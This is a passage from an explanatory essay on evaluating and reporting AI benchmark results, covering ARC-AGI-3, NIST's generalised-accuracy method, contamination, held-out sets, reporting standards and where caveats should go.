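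ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that the model is an artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and ARC Prize warned at the benchmark's launch that saturating it would not prove AGI.

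A sceptic might reply that ARC Prize can never be wrong if it designs a new test whenever a model passes the old one. This is a fair criticism of using ARC-AGI-3 to measure the distance to AGI, since a nearly perfect score did not persuade ARC Prize that the distance was zero. But the criticism does not strengthen the claim that the model can learn any skill, which success at one family of games cannot establish.

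The result does support a claim about similar games. An average that rounds to 99.9% is at least 99.85%, so this configuration lost at most 8.25 percentage points in total across the 55 games and scored at least about 92% on each. If these games are a random sample of those ARC Prize might design, we can be 95% confident that the configuration would score below 92% on at most about 5% of such games.

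### How NIST estimates generalised accuracy

NIST AI 800-3 makes the same kind of inference from a benchmark to a larger population of questions. Keller and colleagues use a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version, in the general form that the textbook chapter *Mixed-effects logistic regression* covers and not in NIST's own notation, is

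log(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *β*ⱼ + *u*ᵢ, where *u*ᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance *σ*²

- ***p*ᵢⱼ** is the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly. The left-hand side converts it to log-odds, which can take any value, so the terms on the right can add up freely without pushing the probability below 0 or above 1.
- ***β*ⱼ** is the ability of model *j*. Statisticians call it a fixed effect, because the evaluator wants to know about these particular models.
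- ***u*ᵢ** is how much easier question *i* is than a typical question, with negative values for harder ones. It is a random effect because, as the slides *Analyzing LLM Evaluations* explain, the questions are a sample from a larger set.
- ***σ*** is how much the questions vary in difficulty.

The evaluator estimates *β* for each model and *σ* for the questions. Generalised accuracy is the average of *p* over the whole distribution of *u*, including difficulty levels that happen to be missing from the benchmark. For example, if *σ* is 2, a model with an ability of 1 answers a typical question correctly 73% of the time, but its generalised accuracy is only about 65%. The average is lower because easy questions can raise *p* by at most 27 percentage points, while hard ones can lower it by up to 73.

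Keller and colleagues tested the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages, but the confidence intervals for generalised accuracy were narrower. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions. For example, the simple version above assumes that a question that is hard for one model is equally hard for the others, apart from differences in ability.

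The method can also help evaluators decide whether to add new questions or run more attempts per question. NIST reports that a group of models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one on reading tables and one on judging logical arguments. Compared with the logic part, the models' results on the table part varied less between attempts at the same question but more between questions. More attempts per question would therefore be more useful for the logic part, and new questions would be more useful for the table part.

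All of this requires the benchmark questions to represent the wider population. SWE-bench Verified does not represent programming in general, because its reviewers selected tasks with clear descriptions. Epoch AI calls it a somewhat biased subset of real-world coding. A mixed model fitted to those tasks can at best estimate accuracy on other clearly described tasks.

Contamination is a more serious problem. Suppose an AI model would solve 60% of new questions but has memorised enough of the public ones to pass 95% of them. The mixed model would estimate a generalised accuracy near 95%, because its data do not separate memorised answers from ability. Adding more memorised public questions would only narrow the interval around this wrong estimate. To detect the error, evaluators need questions the AI has not seen.

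### The limits of held-out sets

A held-out set gradually becomes less reliable if developers keep using it to choose the version with the best score, even if they never see the tasks. The same thing happens when a team chooses a checkpoint by its score on the test set. ARC Prize limits this problem by telling companies not to use its tests for development.

The tasks can also leak. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns of this risk for ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, because evaluators have sent its semi-private tasks to commercial services. But preventing leaks can affect the measurement. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports that a system scored 72.9% on those tasks and that the ban on data retention had lowered its accuracy.

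Held-out sets are often small. ARC Prize gives no confidence interval for Astra's 62.7% on 55 games, but because every game scores between 0% and 100%, the 95% margin of sampling error is at most about 13 points. That is precise enough to put Astra ahead of Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, but might not be enough to put it ahead of a model that scored 55%.

Secret tasks may also resemble the public ones too closely. If they do, a developer can have a model generate millions of similar tasks, check the answers automatically and train on the results. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not companies intended it. As evidence, it cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This shows that the model knew the format, but not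 how much this raised its score.

ARC Prize made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately different from the public ones. This makes them a better test of adaptation, but it makes contamination harder to measure. If a model does better on the public games, those games may be easier, or the model may have trained on them.

Independent testing can take control of the tasks away from developers. In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which keeps its test data in a closed environment. The first three tasks, listed in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, test how well models analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme cannot yet check claims about coding. Participation is voluntary, so developers who expect a poor result can stay away.

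### Wording for a report with no held-out set

Suppose a fictional developer tests a new coding model on 731 public tasks, and it passes 587 (80%). The developer's previous model passed 170 (23%), but in an older harness. The developer has no held-out set and has not checked whether the tasks were in its training data. It should not write that its model "can now solve 80% of real programming problems". It could write:

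"Our new model passed 587 of the 731 public tasks, compared with 170 for our previous model. We also changed the harness, and the new model may have seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training. We have no held-out results, so we do not know how much of the gain would carry over to new tasks."

The developer could strengthen this claim without writing any new tasks. It could run the old model in the new harness to see how much of the gain comes from the harness. It could also report results separately for tasks that date from after the end of the new model's training data. The new model can't have learned those solutions in training, although the developer may still have tuned the harness on them, and newer tasks may differ in difficulty. If the old model passes 256 tasks in the new harness, and 60 of the tasks are recent enough, the report could read:

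"In the same harness, our new model passed 587 of the 731 public tasks (80%) and our previous model passed 256 (35%). The new model passed 39 of the 60 tasks created after its training data ended (65%, 95% interval 52% to 76%), compared with 82% of the older tasks. The older tasks may have been in its training data. We also used all 731 tasks to tune the harness, so even the 65% may overstate how well the model would do on new tasks."

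## Reporting standards and what reports leave out

The developer in the last example had to decide for itself which facts to report with its score. Several organisations and research groups have published standards to guide such decisions. Most items in these standards cover details of the test, such as the number of questions and the model's settings, and fewer cover how strong a conclusion the test can support.

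### What the standards require

NIST wrote its draft guidance, AI 800-2, for technical staff who run automated benchmark tests. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The public could comment until 31 March 2026, and an international guide published in July still cited the draft. Researchers at Princeton University commented that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" as an objective and asked NIST to give reliability the same status. NIST's statistical companion to the draft, AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy.

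*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more specific standard for tests of dangerous capabilities. It covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help somebody misuse chemical or biological agents, and it draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It asks developers to report the number of questions, the exact model version, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score. If a developer compares the model with people, the report should describe those people, because "above human average" means little unless readers know how expert they were.

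Under STREAM, developers should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would falsify their conclusion, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. They should report any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

A made-up example shows why readers need several of these items at once. Suppose a developer decides in advance that a score below 30% on a 50-question test rules out a dangerous capability, and its model answers 12 questions correctly (24%). The score is below the threshold, but the Wilson interval is about 14% to 37%, so the model's true success rate on such questions could be above 30%. The whole interval would be below the threshold only if the model had answered 8 or fewer questions correctly. Readers can't work this out from a report that says only that the model "scored below the threshold", because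 they need the threshold, the score and the number of questions.

The STREAM standard, by McCaslin and colleagues, covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could therefore meet it with a poor test, as long as the report described the test fully.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also requires evaluations themselves to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. In ordinary scientific usage, a result has internal validity if flaws in the test did not produce it, and external validity if it also holds under real-world conditions. It is reproducible if someone else can repeat the test and get a similar result.

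The fictional team with 24 tasks would struggle to meet these requirements. Three of its graders accept incomplete repairs, which weakens internal validity, and it has no held-out set to support a claim about new programs. Disclosing both problems would make the report honest but would not show that the evaluation is valid.

The network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in July 2026 for independent evaluators who run automated tests. *Best Practice* advises them to define precisely what they are measuring before they start, partly because the definition limits what they can later claim. If they change the test along the way, it advises them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It explicitly does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow all its advice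 and still not know whether 60 passes on 100 database-repair tasks justify the claim "can repair databases".

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, argue that asking evaluators to fill in yet more forms duplicates work, and that such forms have rarely caught on. They instead built software that collects published results and shows readers what information is missing. For each result, it displays four things:

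- whether the record includes the settings needed to repeat the test
- how much of the benchmark's documentation is available
- whether the model's developer or somebody else reported the score
- whether scores from different set-ups or organisations agree

The software also traces each score to the exact test used. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH to one part of a variant called MATH-500. An author who writes only "MATH" makes a broader claim than the score supports.

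### What is missing from the public record

Reuel and colleagues applied their software to about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. (Their abstract gives 101,843 and the body 101,955.) They found that 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

To meet the minimum, a report had to state the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, and the maximum answer length for every result. For agent results, it also had to name the harness and include two descriptions of how the evaluators had planned and limited the test. A report that met this minimum might still not let readers reproduce a score, because it could omit random seeds and hardware.

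Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

The software checks only the records in its database, which come from converted test logs, leaderboard pages and volunteers' contributions. If a company published a setting in the appendix of a long report and nobody copied it into the database, the software would count it as missing. The 96.5% is therefore strong evidence that readers who use these public records lack the settings, but weaker evidence that the evaluators never published them.

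The finding on benchmark documentation needs even more caution. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the required information, or 3 of 28 fields. But many of those fields come from "benchmark cards", which another system generates from a benchmark's papers and web pages, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. The median benchmark therefore probably has no card. Even if its paper clearly explains what it measures, the corresponding fields would be empty. Reuel and colleagues also introduced at least one of the fields themselves, for voluntary disclosure, and it was still empty for every benchmark.

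Some evidence suggests that the gaps are not just a product of the database. In *EvalCards*, a separate project with a similar name, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) looked for the details of three models' evaluations. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, they listed eleven capability results, six of them without a metric, and no safety evaluations. This example shows that some reports omit basic information, but one model is not enough to tell how common such gaps are.

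The third finding, on independent checks, is that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Reuel and colleagues found scores that differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of the pairs with several reporters, but in 51.9% (94 of 181) of the groups in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric. The paper's introduction includes only the higher figure. That figure may be more relevant, since scores must use the same metric to be comparable, but a reader needs to know that it describes just 181 groups.

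The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. Suppose two organisations each run the same model once on the same 100 tasks, and its chance of success ranges evenly across the tasks from 0 to 100%. Their scores would differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time. Some of the 94 disagreements may therefore come only from randomness in the model's answers.

### From one model to "AI"

The most basic detail a report can omit is which system it tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers, mostly academic studies that apply language models to fields such as medicine, law and education. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models as a class, although each paper tested particular models. For example, a paper might test one small model and conclude that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis".

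The researchers searched the academic database OpenAlex and found 112,303 candidate papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. A DeepSeek language model read each title and abstract, decided whether the paper qualified, and classified its conclusion. To estimate the model's error rate, the two authors independently classified a sample, and another language model settled their disagreements. They used the resulting 231 classifications to correct the overall figure, which has a 95% interval of 47.3% to 57.9%. A direct count of those 231 papers gives 53.2%, so the result does not depend on the correction.

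Gringras and Salahshoor also checked whether papers disclosed the reasoning mode, the setting that determines whether a model works through a problem before it answers. This setting can change a score greatly, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC Prize's standard harness. Only 111 of 524 papers on models with such a setting (21.2%, Wilson interval about 18% to 25%) disclosed whether it was on. Of the abstracts, 2.2% did.

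The 21.2% comes from papers whose full text the researchers could obtain in machine-readable form, and the figure may be different for other papers. A check of two broad subject areas also suggested that the audit's search had found only about 60% of the eligible papers in those areas.

The audit compares the wording of abstracts with the models tested, and does not check whether the papers' conclusions are true. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge this in a section on what their paper does not do, where they write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". For example, a paper may test only one model and still draw a conclusion that holds for all models.

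Their other main result is the size of that distance, which they measured on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best model available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

But only 18.4% of the papers with full text stated when testing took place. For the rest, the researchers generally assumed it was 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was just 3.52 points. The assumption may therefore place many tests too late, when better models had already appeared. Or authors who report their dates may also be more careful to test recent models. The abstract gives both medians, so readers can see how much the answer depends on the dates, but quoting only the 10.45-point median hides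 this.

A caveat can easily end up where few readers will see it. The paper's subtitle calls the problem "capability misrepresentation", and a footnote explains that this is not meant to accuse individual researchers of bad faith. People who cite the paper will repeat the title, but few will repeat the footnote. Using the word "mismatch" instead would have made the footnote unnecessary.

### What ten tasks are enough for

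A caveat is more useful if it separates what the evidence can establish from what it can't. Pollet and McDermott (2026) do this in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, a study of algorithms that make predictions from hospital records.

The researchers rebuilt 12 published algorithms and tested them on two hospital datasets. For each dataset, they used ten tasks designed to be clinically meaningful, such as predicting organ failure or death, and ten random tasks. In a random task, the algorithm predicts whether an arbitrarily chosen event will appear in a patient's record within an arbitrarily chosen period. Creating these tasks takes no medical expertise, and the researchers wanted to know whether the algorithms would rank in the same order on them as on the clinical tasks.

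The two datasets and two kinds of task gave four settings. The 12 algorithms form 66 pairs, and any two settings agreed on which algorithm was better for 76% to 92% of those pairs. Random rankings would agree on about half. Even the two settings that agreed least differed on only 16 pairs.

Pollet and McDermott write that ten tasks per setting are enough to show that average rankings carry over and that an algorithm's relative performance varies from task to task. They add that a sample of ten is "too small to characterize a latent task space", so the study can't predict which kinds of task will suit which algorithm, which some readers might otherwise have assumed it could. Had they written only the usual "our study is limited by a small number of tasks", readers would have had to guess which findings to doubt.

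The sentence would do more good elsewhere in the paper. It appears in the limitations section near the end, and the abstract does not mention the number of tasks. The researchers placed another caveat better. In the results section, they recommend random tasks for a first comparison and immediately warn that, with only two datasets, conclusions across datasets "remain preliminary". But in the introduction, they list among their contributions that random tasks give "highly reliable estimates" of relative performance, "even across datasets", so someone who reads only the introduction will come away with a stronger claim than the results support.

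### Checklists and box-ticking

Critics of reporting standards worry that authors will fill in only the easy items and consider their reporting complete. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues that gives this worry some support. Of 159 medical papers in leading journals, 96.9% named the model version, which takes only a few words. Fewer included other details that readers need to interpret the score: 49.1% gave the exact prompt, 15.1% addressed the randomness of the model's answers, and 6.3% disclosed whether it had web access.

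However, Ko and colleagues used a checklist to grade papers and did not test what happens when authors follow one, so their audit does not show that checklists make reports worse. It does show which details authors tend to leave out, and a reminder could help with those.

A standard is harder to satisfy mechanically if it includes questions about the conclusion, such as STREAM's item on falsification. The fictional team, which claimed that its training method improves program repair, would have to write something like "We would withdraw this claim if a second training run showed no gain on new tasks." It would then notice that it had done neither a second run nor a test on new tasks. A determined author can still write something empty, such as "We would reconsider if new evidence emerged", but a reviewer can easily spot this.

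Reuel and colleagues avoid some of the box-ticking by extracting information automatically. This saves authors work, but it favours facts that a program can find, such as settings and dates, and doesn't cover whether "reliably" was the right word.

### Caveats that disappear in quotation

Even when a report is careful, important details may be lost when others quote it. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that finds GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, performs poorly at clinical diagnosis with reasoning off, no tools and no web search. The abstract refers to "LLMs", a newspaper runs the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor concludes that no language model can do it.

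That case is hypothetical, but OpenAI's footnote about the different harnesses behind its Astra and Sol scores disappeared in much the same way.

Careful wording can't prevent others from distorting a result, but it makes accidental distortion less likely and makes clear who is responsible for any that remains. In both examples, the most quotable sentence already lacked the caveat. In the first, the abstract's conclusion didn't mention GPT-4o mini. If it had, the journalist would have had to delete the name deliberately, and other readers could have caught the change by checking the abstract.

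### The cost of disclosing a flaw

Suppose the fictional team discloses its three faulty graders and reports 13 to 16 passes out of 24. A rival with the same faulty graders doesn't disclose them and reports 16. A customer who compares the two reports will probably choose the rival. If this happens often, teams will learn to stop looking for flaws, since they can't be blamed for failing to disclose what they never found.

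One answer is to show readers which fields a team left empty, as Evaluation Cards do. The cards have no grades or pass marks, but they let readers distinguish a team that omits its settings from one with nothing to report. This works for standard settings, which every evaluation has, but less well for flaws, because an empty field for known exploits could mean that the team found none, never looked or chose not to disclose them. That field would need to record how the team searched, even if it found nothing. Reuel and colleagues received encouraging feedback in interviews but have not yet systematically studied how people use the cards, so it is too early to tell whether readers will treat an empty field as a warning.

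Another answer is to make disclosure compulsory, so that authors who report weaknesses no longer compete with authors who leave them out. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist and want journals to enforce it and funders to make it a condition of grants. This could work for academic papers, but it would not reach companies that publish results on their own websites, where many of the claims in earlier sections appeared.

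Some details are too sensitive to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave these out, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Developers could do the same with an exploit they have not yet fixed. Readers would then not have to rely on the developer's word alone, and the developer could withhold the method without appearing to hide something.

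Readers can also change the incentive by assuming the worst plausible case wherever a report leaves something out. The rival's unexplained 16 then counts for less than the team's documented range of 13 to 16. This takes more effort than comparing two numbers, and most readers won't do it, so a regulator, journal or large customer would have to do it for them.

### Caution that misleads

A report that understates what AI can do also misinforms its readers, and some authors respond to these problems by claiming as little as possible. In 2021 Bowman described how researchers kept citing failures of old systems as evidence about current ones. The audit by Gringras and Salahshoor suggests that researchers could still make this mistake. The best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older in 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025 (9.2%) and in 185 of 3,868 papers from 2026 (4.8%).

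These percentages may be too high. Only 33 of the 2026 papers name GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others counted name only "ChatGPT", which the researchers treated as GPT-3.5 unless they had a specific version. ChatGPT has run on many models, so some of these papers may have tested a newer one. Between 0.9% and 4.8% of the 2026 papers relied on such an old model, and poor reporting makes a more precise estimate impossible.

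Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether papers with negative conclusions are especially likely to use outdated models, and could not confirm that they are. As in the biology trial, this result does not prove that there is no difference, but the audit does not support the claim that sceptics choose weak models.

"AI cannot diagnose patients" is as broad a claim as "AI can diagnose patients", though it sounds more cautious. To support it, an author would need evidence about every available model, with the best tools and prompts, and one model's failure provides very little of that. An author can report the failure without exaggerating it by naming the model, the date and the settings, and saying whether better models were available.

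Vague warnings are a milder form of the same problem. According to PYMNTS, when NIST launched its AITE testing programme, it cautioned against reading too much into the early results because the first version has relatively few datasets and tasks. Readers can therefore tell what the warning applies to, and that it should matter less as NIST adds more. They could not have learned either from a general warning such as "Results should be interpreted with caution".

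### Where to put a limitation

A limitation that changes the meaning of a claim belongs in the same sentence as the claim. Readers who skim will see it, and people who quote the sentence will usually include it. The table applies this to four claims from the studies above. The left column shows how a hurried reader might write each claim, except for the third, which is close to the study's own wording.

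| Limitation left out or placed elsewhere | Limitation in the same sentence |
|---|---|
| AI fails at clinical diagnosis. | GPT-4o mini, tested without reasoning, tools or web search, did poorly on our diagnosis questions. |
| Almost no AI evaluations can be reproduced. | In a database built from test logs, leaderboards and volunteers' contributions, 96.5% of entries lack at least one setting needed to repeat the test. |
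| Random tasks rank algorithms reliably, even across datasets. | On two hospital datasets with ten tasks per setting, different settings agreed on the better algorithm for 76% to 92% of pairs. |
| Researchers test models that are 10 points behind the best available. | The median gap was 10.45 points when we estimated most of the test dates, but 3.52 points in the 746 papers that stated them. |

Under the worst-case test from the first section, the sentence needs to include only the limitations that could overturn the claim. Including every limitation would make the sentence unreadable.

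Where a limitation belongs in a report can therefore depend on the claim it affects. Pollet and McDermott did not systematically repeat their training with different random seeds, so some of the differences between their algorithms may be luck. The same three algorithms came last in all four settings, which luck is unlikely to explain, so a line in the limitations section is enough for that claim. But in one setting, second and third place differed by less than 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. An author who wanted to claim that the second-placed algorithm was better in that setting would have to say in the same sentence that the training had not been systematically repeated.
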